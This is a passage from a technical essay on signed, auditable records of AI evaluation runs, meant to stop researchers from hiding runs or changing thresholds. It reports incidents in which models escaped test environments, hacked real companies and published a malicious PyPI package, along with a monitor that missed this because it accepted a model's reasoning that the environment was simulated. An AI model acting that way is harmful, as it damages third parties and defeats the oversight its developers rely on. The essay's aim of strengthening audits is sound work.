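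Studio 11's *mlflow-falsify* (2026) is a small MLflow plugin that connects runs to such a declaration. The researcher saves the declaration in a file called .prml.yaml. When a run opens, the plugin looks for that file in the current folder and the folders above it, then adds tags like these to the run (the values are invented):

```
prml.metric          tasks_solved
prml.comparator      <
prml.threshold       15
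prml.dataset_id      hacking-100
prml.manifest_hash   7d41c8...
```

Together, the first four lines declare that the model should solve fewer than 15 tasks on this dataset. The last line is the hash of the whole file, which according to Studio 11 also fixes the random seed. The hash would expose a later change from 15 to 21, as long as the developer keeps the file.

The plugin skips missing or malformed fields without warning, and it never stops a run. If Smith misspells "threshold" in the file, the run can go ahead without a threshold tag. If she starts the program from a folder where the plugin can't find the file, the run looks like any other MLflow run. This is sensible for everyday research, where a typo in a label shouldn't end a two-day job, but it is a poor choice for a safety evaluation because an auditor can't tell whether a missing threshold is due to a typo or a decision not to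 commit to one.

A developer could keep the plugin and add a stricter check on the tracking server that blocks a run in an evaluation project from opening if any field is missing. The check would run before the model attempts any tasks, so Smith would lose only the time it takes to correct the file.

MLflow doesn't protect the tags, so the signed start entry should also contain the declaration's hash. But the hash doesn't prove when Smith wrote the declaration. After seeing a score of 20, she could declare a threshold of 21 and open a new run containing the old results. Or she could prepare three declarations, with thresholds of 15, 18 and 21, and show the auditor only the one the score satisfies. The developer can prevent both by entering every declaration in the chain, and anchoring it, before the first run.

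The plugin's tags don't record how many runs were planned or how their results would be combined, and this omission matters most for selective reporting. If Smith ran the test ten times, all ten runs would carry the same valid declaration, and she could still publish the lowest score. The declaration should therefore say, for example, "one run" or "ten runs, reported as an average", and the auditor should compare that with the number of runs counted.

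### Comparing the tracker with other records

None of these measures will reveal a run that a researcher never recorded in the tracker. To find such runs, an auditor needs a list of runs that someone other than the researcher keeps.

| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler, which assigns programs to machines | The user, command and times of each job | Several tests inside one job |
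| Accelerator use (accelerators are the chips that run large models, such as GPUs) | Which chips were busy, and for how long | What the chips were computing |
| Model access | Who loaded the weights or sent requests to the model | Copies of the weights on other systems |

Suppose the auditor asks about all evaluation jobs in March. The scheduler has 1,240 of them, and the tracker has 1,187 finished runs and 31 failed ones:

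```
Jobs launched                    1,240
Finished runs in the tracker    −1,187
Failed runs in the tracker      −   31
                                ------
Unexplained                         22
```

After subtracting totals, the auditor should match each job to its runs by job number. The totals can match even when a job has no run, because another job may have opened two. This is likely with the inspect-mlflow package, which creates a parent run as well as a run for each test. The launcher can log the job number as a parameter, since MLflow does not allow parameters to be changed later. The search should also include runs marked as deleted.

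Most of the 22 jobs probably have ordinary explanations. Smith's colleagues may have cancelled some while they were still in the queue. A machine may have failed before the program could open a run, or the scheduler may have restarted a job under a new number. Somebody may have launched a short job to check that the software was installed correctly. A job launched shortly before midnight on 31 March might have its run recorded in April. If the tracker was down for an hour, the auditor would see a cluster of missing runs from many users.

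Accelerator records help separate these cases from more worrying ones. Suppose 9 of the 22 jobs used no accelerator time, 6 stopped within two minutes, and 4 failed and then restarted under numbers that do appear in the tracker. The other 3 each ran on eight accelerators for six hours, about as long as a full hacking test. The auditor should ask for the output of those three jobs and use the model-access records to see which weights they loaded.

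The 22 missing jobs are less than 2% of the total, but in the earlier example, hiding nine runs gave a dangerous model a better-than-even chance of passing. The auditor should check whether the missing jobs belong to the same model or the same test, since that matters much more than the percentage.

This comparison will miss some runs. A test that sends its requests to a shared model server needs no accelerators of its own, so Smith could run it from a laptop without going through the scheduler. A long job labelled as training could contain ten runs of the hacking test. The developer might also test the model on rented machines or through an outside partner. Even when every job matches a run, the score in the tracker could be false.

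The developer's infrastructure staff usually control all three kinds of record, so a determined developer could remove a job from each of them. This would require help from more people than deleting a run from the tracker, and it would be harder still if a cloud provider or testing partner kept its own copy.

Model-access records would close the largest gap, and at least one developer is building something relevant. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of the company's safety goals, reports in an October 2026 update that the company now signs all of its internal token traffic (the text that passes into and out of its models) and has a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. The signing has so far caught one harmless glitch. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of goals the company has completed or changed, says the project is meant to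 detect attackers who modify a model after training. If the company logged the signed traffic and let auditors search the log, the auditors could also count the tests that staff had run.

### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

In July 2026 Anthropic had to find every evaluation run of a certain kind in its own records, and its first attempt missed some. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. On 23 July Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. It found three incidents on 24 July, notified the affected organisations and its testing partner, Irregular, on 27 July, and published an account on 30 July.

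The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six runs:

- **Claude Opus 4.7, four runs:** The fictional target shared its name with a real company. The model broke into that company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- **Claude Mythos 5, one run:** The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
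- **An internal research model, one run:** The model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after realising that the target was real.

All six runs took place in Irregular's test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

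Outsiders could not check the figure of 141,006 runs. The announcement did not list the runs, give the total number of cybersecurity evaluations, or explain how staff had decided which ones could have reached the internet. Anthropic was still discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and promised to release one lightly redacted transcript. Readers therefore had to trust that staff had picked the right runs and that the search had found every incident among them.

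The first assumption was wrong. Anthropic disclosed on 9 September that its original search had not covered a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during another of these tests. The company had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside reviewer. Preparing for the review exposed the gap, which is a fairly good argument for outside reviews.

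Anthropic then searched far more widely:

| | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 141,006 evaluation runs | About 481 million transcripts |
| Coverage | Runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet | Its red team's transcripts, many other evaluations, training environments, logs of subordinate agents and more |
| Method | Search by an AI agent | Automated scan for signs of internet access, then review by Claude of the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged |
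| Result | Three incidents in six runs | The same three and the fourth, for seven runs in total |

The second search found all four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or greater severity. It is much stronger evidence than the first because the company no longer had to guess in advance which runs mattered. But the result still depends on Claude recognising an incident in a transcript, and Anthropic found that a different monitor, also based on one of its models, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 run. That monitor accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that the environment was simulated, and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

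A complete, numbered list of cybersecurity runs would have made the first search easier, but only if staff had used it to scan every run without first deciding which ones were at risk. Everybody involved believed that these tests had no internet access, so a field for network access would have contained "none" for all seven runs, and a search for runs with internet access would have found nothing.

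In August, Anthropic admitted that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of one transcript in ten would have had about a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of including at least one of the seven runs.

METR's review could settle some points that outsiders can't check. Its agreement with Anthropic initially ran for eight weeks and gave it access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the report covers the company's use of AI in research and is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

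Anthropic disclosed its own mistake, but according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI chose not to disclose its agents' hijacking of a German-language wiki until Reuters reported it. An outsider who counted only the incidents that companies announced would have missed that one.

### Anthropic's goal of centralised records

Anthropic's roadmap sets a goal, called "eyes on everything", that would make such searches easier. By 1 January 2027, the company aims to keep comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including both staff and AI models.

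Centralised records could supply the independent list of jobs that an auditor needs to compare with the tracker. But the goal's public description doesn't mention access for auditors or protection against later changes, and it doesn't specify whether every evaluation counts as a critical activity. The company would also control both lists, so an auditor would still want the company to anchor them.

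The goal was still open when Anthropic updated the roadmap on 19 October 2026. By then, the company had announced that it finished another goal, on testing its safeguards, almost three months early, but it has not reported any progress on centralised records in its published updates.

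## The engineering cost

The computing and storage needed for signed records are cheap for ordinary evaluation runs. Most of a developer's spending would go to engineers who adapt old programs, connect different trackers and keep the signing service running.

### Signing and storing the runs

The 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026 are a realistic number to start from. Suppose each run has a 5 MB transcript, about as much text as ten novels, and a signed envelope of 500 bytes, the size that ar-io-mlflow produces:

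```
Transcripts:  141,006 × 5 MB       ≈ 705 GB
Envelopes:    141,006 × 500 bytes  ≈ 70.5 MB
```

In June 2026 Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* listed single-region standard storage at about 2 cents per gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte) per month. At that rate, all the transcripts would cost about $13 a month to store, and the envelopes less than a cent. Archive storage, meant for rarely opened files, would reduce the transcripts' cost to about 79 cents a month. Google charges for at least a year of archive storage per file, but a safety record should last longer than that. Google would also charge about $7 to write the transcripts as separate files and about $40 to read them all back once.

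Making the storage immutable adds almost nothing to the bill, because Google charges for locking a retention period as a single ordinary operation, and a thousand of those cost half a cent. However, the developer can no longer delete transcripts to save money. Keeping a second copy with another company would roughly double the storage cost, and transferring it out of Google's cloud would add about $79.

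Signing also takes little time. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports about 9 milliseconds to sign a record containing one hash. At that speed, one machine could sign all 141,006 runs in 21 minutes, or 42 minutes if each run has separate start and end entries.

According to AWS's *Amazon S3*, some of Amazon's cheaper storage classes bill any file under 128 KB as if it were 128 KB. A developer that stored each 500-byte envelope as its own file in one of these classes would pay for more than 250 times the space it used. Putting each hour's envelopes in one file avoids this.

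### Long transcripts and many agents

The 5 MB figure is a guess, and an AI agent could easily exceed it. At each step of a task, the program running the agent typically sends the model the whole conversation so far. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and each adds 5 KB. If the logging software stores each addition once, the transcript is 5 MB. If it stores every request in full, the total is 5 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000), or about 2.5 GB. The software should therefore store each piece of text once and refer to it by its hash afterwards.

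The number of transcripts can grow as well. Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million of them. At Google's prices, the estimate changes like this:

| Assumption | Size | Standard storage, per month | Archive storage, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141,006 runs at 5 MB | 705 GB | $13 | $0.79 |
| 141,006 runs at 2.5 GB | 353 TB | $6,600 | $390 |
| 481 million transcripts at 5 MB | 2,400 TB | $45,000 | $2,700 |

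A frontier developer could afford even the cost in the last row, though other charges start to matter at that scale. Writing 481 million separate files to archive storage would cost about $24,000, as much as storing them for nine months. Packing a thousand transcripts into each file would reduce that to $24. Sending the whole collection from Google's cloud to another provider would cost about $184,000, more than five years of archive storage, so the transfer would be the main expense for a developer that wants an outside copy of everything.

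When thousands of agents run at once, the signing service comes under more strain than the storage does. Suppose 10,000 agents each complete a step every ten seconds. Together they produce 1,000 steps a second and, at 5 KB each, 432 GB a day. A service that took 9 milliseconds per signature could sign only about 110 steps a second, so it would fall behind immediately. (An ordinary processor can usually sign faster than that, but the developer doesn't need to rely on it.)

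The service can instead put each second's steps into a Merkle tree and sign only the root. Proving that one step was in the tree would take ten hashes, or 320 bytes. Signing only the start and end of each run would take even fewer signatures, but somebody could alter an agent's early steps at any time before the run finished. Signing a root every second leaves them only about a second to do so.

### Hashing the weights

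A large model's weights might take up 1 TB. Hashing them at 2 GB a second takes 500 seconds. That is acceptable once, but repeating it for each of the 141,006 runs would take 816 days of machine time. The model server should therefore hash the weights when it loads them and attach the same manifest hash to every run until it loads different weights.

The speed of 2 GB a second is an assumption too, and some methods are much slower. Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU, depending on the method. At the slowest speed, hashing 1 TB would take about 50 minutes.

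Their system, Sentry, moves the hashing to the graphics chip (GPU), where the weights have to go anyway. Normal signing software feeds a model's files through the CPU one piece after another. Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many blocks at the same time. It then combines the hashes in pairs, as in a Merkle tree, until one remains. Gan and Ghodsi built three versions:

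- **In place:** Sentry reads each layer of the model wherever it happens to be in the GPU's memory. This was usually the fastest version and needed little extra memory.
- **Coalesced:** Sentry first copies all the layers into one continuous block, so it needs twice the memory.
- **Per layer:** Sentry produces a separate hash for each layer as well as one for the model. This was usually the slowest version, but it can show which layer somebody changed.

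They compared these versions with CPU hashing on five models, using a workstation with an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU and a 64-core AMD processor. The in-place version was mostly between 11 and 269 times faster. The 269-fold gain was for SHA-3, which CPUs compute slowly. For SHA-256, which modern CPUs have special instructions to compute, the gains across all three versions ranged from 1.1 to 30 times. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, SHA-256 hashing of GPT2-XL reached 52 times the CPU's speed.

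Datasets need a different method because training programs shuffle them and often mix several sources. Sentry hashes each item separately and adds the hashes together, so the total is the same in any order. It keeps a running total for each source and compares it with the signed value at the end. With small batches, checking authenticity took 41% of data-processing time on the CPU system and 13% with Sentry for a set of images, and 76% and 5% for a set of short texts. The whole process also ran up to 27 times faster for the images and up to 10 times faster for the texts, but part of that gain came from moving other work, such as decoding and resizing images, to the GPU.

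These results apply only partly to frontier models. A terabyte of weights is about 116 times the size of GPT2-XL and has to be split across many chips. Each chip could hash its own share and pass the result on, so the method should scale fairly well, but Gan and Ghodsi tested only models that fit on one GPU. Sentry also works only on NVIDIA's chips, so a developer using Google's TPUs would have to hash on the CPU instead.

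Sentry's hash of a model in memory also differs from the hashes of the model's files, so the manifest would need both. Gan and Ghodsi assume that whoever signs the model is honest, so Sentry could catch an intruder who swapped the weights on disk but not a developer who signed the wrong model.

This speed isn't necessary for most evaluation records. A CPU can hash a checkpoint in the background while other work continues, and the 50 hacking tasks are tiny. Sentry would be more useful to a developer that wanted to check the weights every time a server loaded them.

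### Adding signatures to existing systems

It is harder to put a price on fitting signatures into the software that researchers already use. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, tested a prototype built at Intel Labs that signs a record of each step in making a model. They connected it to Kubeflow, an open-source platform that runs machine-learning jobs as a series of steps and keeps its own records of them. Atlas works roughly as follows:

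1. A small program runs alongside each job and follows Kubeflow's records of its runs, files and events.
2. It hashes the files going in and out, and lists them in a manifest. The manifest uses C2PA, a format created to show where photographs and videos came from.
3. It adds a statement from Intel TDX, a hardware feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and reports which software is running.
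4. It signs the manifest, saves it locally and then submits it to a modified version of Rekor, an append-only log of software signatures. This version of Rekor accepts only manifests that are properly signed and have valid hardware measurements.
5. When a later step uses one of the files, Atlas checks the file and its history against the log.

Because Atlas relies on Kubeflow's standard interfaces, Spoczynski and colleagues didn't have to change their training programs much. But they had to write a library of about 2,300 lines of code, since existing C2PA tools had poor support for machine-learning models.

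In their main case study, Spoczynski and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, meaning they trained an existing version further for a particular task. They also fine-tuned a BGE reranker, a model that sorts search results. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every test, mostly from generating manifests. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and saving earlier results and running checks in parallel cut it by up to half. They describe these tests as preliminary.

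On a $100 million training run, 8% would be $8 million. The percentage may well be lower on a long run, because manifests are generated per file and a long run does far more computing between files. But frontier training uses thousands of chips at once, which could raise it. Spoczynski and colleagues leave coordination across training machines to future work, and note that hardware support for checking GPUs and other accelerators is still limited. A developer that only wanted to sign tracker records could save money by leaving out the hardware isolation, but auditors would then have to put more trust in the developer's machines.

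Spoczynski and colleagues warn that traditional job schedulers often lack the detailed monitoring that a system like theirs needs. Evaluation programs will have similar gaps. Suppose Smith's company has 60 of them, and 45 already log to MLflow. A signing plugin on the tracking server covers those 45, apart from a few lines of code to hash the transcripts. The other 15 write their results to text files. If each takes an engineer three days to convert, the work will take nine weeks of engineering time, some of it spent on programs whose original developers have left.

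A large company may use MLflow in one team, Weights & Biases in another and its own software in a third. The trackers name the same settings differently, and one test can appear in two of them. The solution that takes the least work is probably a short common record with the fields an auditor needs, plus the hash of the full original entry. Each tracker needs an adapter that fills in the common record, and somebody has to repair the adapter whenever the tracker's software changes. One service should issue the run numbers for all the trackers. Otherwise a researcher could run five tests in each of two trackers and report the last one as "run 5 of 5" when there were ten.

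For a rough total, suppose two engineers spend six months building all this and one then maintains it, and each engineer costs $500,000 a year including overheads. The company would pay $500,000 to build the system and $500,000 a year to maintain it, compared with $13 a month to store the transcripts.

### Running the verifier

Somebody also has to check the records regularly, because a developer that discovers a broken chain three years later may be unable to explain it. AWS will recompute the checksums of stored files for $0.004 per gigabyte plus small fixed charges, or about $3 for the 705 GB of transcripts. It helps that AWS does this computing instead of the developer. If the checksums use the same method as the anchored hashes, an auditor can compare the two without downloading a transcript. The auditor still needs separate software to check the signatures, links and anchors.

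Investigating failed checks takes longer than running the checks. A changed number format or an expired key can make a genuine record fail. If this happened to one run in a thousand, the developer would have 141 failures to explain, which would take about 70 hours at half an hour each.

A valid signature also doesn't show whether the transcript contains anything alarming, so a person or a program has to read it. Anthropic's first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. If each averaged 50,000 tokens and the computing cost $1 per million tokens, one reading would cost $460,000. The average length and the price are assumptions, but the estimate suggests that reading a large record can easily cost more than keeping it.

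### When the signing service is down

Suppose the signing service fails for three hours when Smith's hacking test is in its thirtieth hour and 10,000 accelerators are working on other jobs that the service also covers. The company must have decided in advance whether these runs continue during the outage.

In a fail-closed system, a run stops when its record can't be signed or stored. Smith loses 30 hours of work. At an assumed $3 per accelerator per hour, leaving 10,000 accelerators idle for three hours costs the company $90,000. Even a service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, which would cost about $260,000. Researchers would soon ask for a way to bypass the system.

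If the system is fail-open, as the ar-io-mlflow plugin is, runs continue without signatures when signing fails. Smith's test, for example, finishes at 3 pm, and she could change the 16 to a 6 before anyone signs the result.

A better arrangement for most developers would let the research continue but hold up any release that depends on it:

1. When Smith's test ends at 3 pm, the tracking server writes the record in its final form, hashes it and adds it to a local queue.
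2. The server sends the 32-byte hash to a second place, such as the auditor's own system, if it can reach one.
3. When the signing service returns at 5 pm, it signs everything in the queue. Each entry shows when the run ended, when the service received it, and that it was late.
4. The company's release system checks that every required evaluation has a signed and anchored entry. Until then, nobody can release the model.

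| Policy | Smith's test | The record | A release planned for 4 pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed | Stops in its thirtieth hour | Has no unsigned results | Waits until Smith repeats the test |
| Fail-open | Finishes | Has an unsigned result that she can change | Goes ahead |
| Queue and hold | Finishes | Has a late signature that auditors can look into | Waits until the entry is signed and anchored |

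With hourly anchors, the release would be about two hours late. That seems acceptable, since companies delay releases for much less important reasons.

If step 2 also fails, an administrator could alter the queued result between 3 pm and 5 pm, so the company should repeat any late test whose score is close to the threshold. A damaged disk could also destroy the queue. If the runs began before the outage, an auditor would then find signed start entries with no matching ends.

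A model server that refuses requests without a signed start entry is fail-closed too. During an outage, it would have to accept a start entry from the queue, or no new tests could begin. The hold works only if staff can't release a model outside the release system. For emergencies, such as an urgent fix to a safeguard, two senior people could sign an exception, which would go into the chain like any other record.

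Atlas includes parts of this arrangement. It stores its manifests in a local cache before they reach the log, although the cache is mainly meant to speed up checking. Spoczynski and colleagues also suggest that research environments could focus their checks on publication or deployment, while banks and hospitals might check every stage.

### Whether the main barriers are technical

*Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026), a proposal published by the research organisation RAND, argues that the technology for such records is already good enough. Companies that make DNA to order can't easily tell whether a customer designed a sequence for a harmful purpose, so Berke and colleagues want AI design tools to produce a tamper-evident history that travels with the sequence. It would use hash chains, append-only logs and signing keys tied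 to particular hardware, all of which they call mature.

They consider three other obstacles more serious: nobody has the authority to run the shared infrastructure, the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and institutions have little capacity to review the records and act on them. They recommend that policymakers design the governance before anyone invests further in the technology. In the meantime, DNA companies would try out voluntary submissions, and regulators would work out how the records fit existing rules on research that could be misused.

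Getting organisations to agree on a system is a smaller obstacle for experiment tracking than for biological design. A biological design may pass through several tools and organisations before it reaches a DNA company, and all of them need to use the same system. A frontier developer can sign its own runs without anyone's permission, and needs outsiders only to receive the anchors and perhaps hold a second copy.

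The burden is heavier for small organisations. Spending $500,000 a year is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, the threshold for New York's strictest rules. One full-time engineer is a tenth of the staff at a ten-person outside testing group. Large developers could reduce this burden by publishing their adapters and verification software.

The shortage of reviewers is probably the most serious of the three for trackers as well. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and an auditor could receive thousands of valid signatures but lack the staff to read the signed transcripts.

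However, Berke and colleagues' general claim is too optimistic for frontier developers. Hash chains and signatures are mature, but nobody has published a test of a system like Atlas on a training run spread across thousands of chips. Finding runs that the tracker never recorded is also partly a technical problem, because it requires missing scheduler and model-access records that better governance wouldn't produce.

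Developers should also start signing records before the governance is settled, because a hash anchored in 2028 can't show that nobody changed a transcript in 2026. They can decide later who may inspect the records. The common record should carry a version number so that developers can add fields when regulators or auditors ask for them.

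## The burden on researchers

Even if the company pays for the signing service, Smith and her colleagues have to work with it every day. How much it bothers them depends mainly on how often they have to do something themselves, such as fill in a form or wait for a colleague's approval.

### Ordinary work under a strict record

Before a full hacking test, Smith might run three tasks to check that the model's terminal works, then try again with a longer time limit. She can delete these runs from an ordinary tracker, but a complete record numbers and keeps every run. "Run 40 of 40" would look bad next to a published score, even if 36 of the 40 were quick checks. The signing service could count short trials separately, because the start entry already states how many tasks the researcher planned. Auditors should then add up the tasks as well as the runs, since 17 trials of three tasks each could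 cover the whole test.

Debugging produces even more entries. A program may crash ten times in an hour while Smith hunts for a typo in its settings, and each crash would leave a signed start entry and an end entry marked "failed". If the software writes both entries, they take none of her time, but having to explain every crash would be maddening. She should only have to explain runs that stopped after the model had attempted at least one task, because a run that crashes earlier has no score to hide.

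Researchers can rename runs as easily as they do now if the signed record identifies each run by its number. They can change "test2_final_new" to a clearer name without changing the signed record, and the tracker can keep a list of old names for anyone who needs it.

Researchers often delete failed runs to keep their charts readable, but hiding them works just as well. Failed training runs cost more to keep because they can leave large checkpoints. At the storage price used earlier, a 1 TB checkpoint costs about $19 a month, and 500 would cost about $9,300 a month. The team can delete a checkpoint's weights and keep their hash, unless a safety evaluation used them.

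Suppose a grader bug rejected correct answers in 30 runs. In an ordinary tracker, Smith could overwrite all 30 scores with a short script. With signed records, she has to add entries that supersede the old ones and get a colleague to approve them, which could take an afternoon if she does it run by run. To save time, she could list all 30 runs with their old and new scores in one correction, which the colleague could approve once. A script should regrade every run that used the faulty grader, so that Smith can't correct only the scores she dislikes.

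The hardest habit to protect is sharing unfinished results. Smith might send colleagues a link when the model has solved 9 of the first 20 tasks and comment that this looks alarming. If the comment is permanent, she may worry about how a regulator will read it in three years and wait until she is sure before telling anyone. That delay would be bad for safety. The tracker could label the score as partial and leave comments out of the signed record, except those that explain why someone stopped a run or excluded a task. A court could still demand the comments, as it could demand emails.

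### Evidence from trackers

*Machine Learning Experiment Management Tools* surveyed 81 practitioners and found that 69% used such tools. About three-quarters of the users said the tools made their experiments more efficient. The study also had 15 students each build models in three ways: with Neptune, with DVC (a command-line tool that tracks versions of data and models), and with their own methods, such as spreadsheets. The order varied between groups. The students then answered questions about their past runs, such as which one had the lowest error.

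| Method | Questions attempted | Wrong answers among those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Neptune | 98% | 7% |
| DVC | 96% | 29% |
| No special tool | 84% | 48% |

Neptune's error rate was significantly lower than that of either DVC or no tool, but the difference between DVC and no tool was not statistically significant. The finding that probably carries over to AI laboratories is that a good tracker makes logging worth a researcher's effort. A signature doesn't help Smith in this way, because she can already find her runs without it. It benefits auditors and customers. Some participants even listed immutable file storage as a limitation of certain tools.

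The survey is a weaker guide to how frontier developers would react. Only 23% of participants had ever done more than 100 runs in one project, and 32 of the 81 came from a freelancing website. Among non-users who knew about the tools, the most common reason for not using them was a lack of knowledge or experience (37%), which is unlikely to hold back staff at a frontier laboratory. The next was a preference for customised or in-house tools (25%), which could well be a problem there.

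### Evidence from software signing

Signing does little for the signer, so it matters whether a rule can make people do it. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared four websites where developers share software or models. The table gives the paper's figures for 2023.

| Registry | Policy on signing | Files or changes signed | Valid signatures among those |
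|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java software) | Mandatory | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (packaged programs) | Optional, with a built-in signing tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python software) | Optional, then withdrawn in May | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (AI models) | None | 0.1% | 23.9% |

The rule on Maven Central got people to sign, but more than a quarter of their signatures failed the check, nearly always because of a problem with the key, such as an expired or missing one. Docker Hub's perfect score is weaker evidence, because Schorlemmer and colleagues counted every signature they found there as valid on the grounds that its tool doesn't let anyone upload an invalid one. Still, a good tool should prevent bad signatures. Schorlemmer and colleagues predict that a registry with both a rule and a dedicated tool would get many good signatures, though none of the four registries had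 tried it.

Signing rates did not measurably change after news of attacks such as SolarWinds in December 2020, when intruders spread malicious code through a widely used product. An AI developer therefore shouldn't expect a scandal at another company to persuade its researchers to sign their runs.

The effect of rules should carry over, and may be stronger in a company, which can order its staff to comply in ways a public website can't order volunteers. But researchers will probably tolerate less manual work than volunteers do. A volunteer who publishes a package once a month can put up with a fiddly signing step, but Smith's team might launch 200 runs a week.

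Schorlemmer and colleagues also found that on Docker Hub the chance of a signature rose from 2.5% to 88% once somebody had signed an earlier version of the same package. They conclude that getting started is the hard part. Another explanation is that some people like signing and do it every time, and the study's data can't distinguish between the two. If getting started is the hard part, a developer should put most of its effort into making the first signed run easy.

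Signing with a company login would remove the keys that caused most of the failures. In *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 security practitioners from 13 companies about Sigstore, a free service that works this way. The user logs in with an existing account, such as a Google account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that soon expires, so there is no long-term key to lose. Eight interviewees praised its ease of use. Six complained about its log of signatures, mostly because it is public and could expose details of private work or because it is hard to use offline. Six complained about delays or limits on how many signatures they could make.

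An AI developer would run into both problems with the free service and would probably need its own installation. Only two interviewees had managed to set one up. The interviewees were also receptive, since Kalu and colleagues recruited them largely through contacts in software security, and many had a say in which tool to use. Researchers who are required to sign may be less patient. Even the 18 specialists interviewed for *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024) disagreed about how important signing is. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026), which examines problems that users of five login-based tools reported on GitHub, argues that such tools move the difficulties elsewhere.

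### Evidence from laboratory notebooks

Electronic laboratory notebooks are a closer parallel to recording everyday research, and scientists have been slow to adopt them. *Electronic lab notebooks*, a review, cites a survey in which 98% of respondents had heard of them but 11% used one in their research group.

Trials with volunteers can make a new electronic lab notebook look more popular than it will be. *Implementing an institution-wide electronic lab notebook initiative* (Foster, Whipple and Rios, 2022) describes how Indiana University's medical school first tried one in 15 volunteer laboratories. In that group, 67% of survey respondents used the notebook at least half the time. After the school opened it to everyone, 50% of respondents did, and the share who thought it made their laboratory more efficient fell from 73% to 53%. Only 21 people answered the first survey and 60 the second,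 and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply, so actual use could be even lower.

Researchers also resent the paperwork they already have. *Digital transformation in laboratory documentation* (Jäger, Zagrodnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 55 people at a German university, most of whom still used spreadsheets and paper notebooks. Of those surveyed, 67% complained about the time documentation took. After 22 months, the university's new electronic notebook had 237 users and 4,263 experiments, or about 18 each. Smith could create 18 runs in a morning of debugging, so a form that is tolerable in a biology laboratory could be unbearable in an AI laboratory.

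NIH's *Electronic Lab Notebooks (ELNs)* (2024) is a precedent for pairing a rule with a tool. The US government's medical research agency banned new paper notebooks in its own laboratories after June 2024 and gave them a choice of two electronic ones. But LabArchives, which makes one of them, publishes no official software library for adding entries automatically, so researchers wrote their own, *labapi*. An AI developer needs to provide such a library, because programs create nearly all the entries in an experiment tracker.

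### What each design asks of the researcher

Suppose Smith's team launches 200 runs a week, a form takes three minutes to fill in, and a colleague needs ten minutes to approve a run.

| Design | What Smith has to do | Time per week | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic capture | Nothing | None | Can't record why she ran the test |
| One added line of code | Add it once to each program | Almost none | She may forget it or reuse an old program |
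| Form | Enter the purpose, threshold and planned runs | 10 hours | People type anything to get past it |
| Second person's approval | Find a colleague and wait | 33 hours of colleagues' time | A tired colleague approves without reading |

Automatic capture adds the least work for researchers when it happens in a system they already use. *MLXP* (2024), which presents a lightweight alternative to the big trackers, argues that MLflow offers little help with launching many jobs and that the equivalent features in Weights & Biases take effort to learn. A developer should therefore add the recording to its existing job launcher instead of making researchers switch to a new one.

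Forms and approvals are worth having because software can't determine what Smith intended or whether her reason for excluding a task makes sense, but they can't apply to all 200 runs. If only four of those runs support a safety decision, the forms take 12 minutes a week and the approvals take 40.

### Light and full records

That calculation suggests keeping two levels of record. The software automatically writes a light entry for every run, with the run and job numbers, the hashes of the weights and transcripts, the test version, the settings, the times and the score. These entries are enough to keep the count of runs complete. Runs that the company will cite in a safety decision get a full record, which adds the declared threshold, the number of planned runs, the safeguards in force and a colleague's signature.

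Smith shouldn't choose the grade of her own run, especially after seeing the score. The company's safety team could write a rule in advance, such as "full record for any listed safety test on a model we may release", and the job launcher could apply it. Smith could raise a run to the higher grade at any time, but lowering it would need approval from someone outside her team. The rule and any changes to it should also go into the signed chain, because otherwise the company could remove a test from the list unnoticed.

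A light run that later turns out to matter can be only partly upgraded. Suppose Smith tries the hacking test on checkpoint 41 when nobody expects to release it. The model solves 6 tasks, and a month later the company picks that checkpoint. She can add a description of the safeguards and ask a colleague to read the transcripts, if the company kept them. But she can't declare a threshold in advance, because the run has already happened. And if she had made ten light runs, upgrading only the one with the lowest score would be the selective reporting that the full record is meant to prevent.

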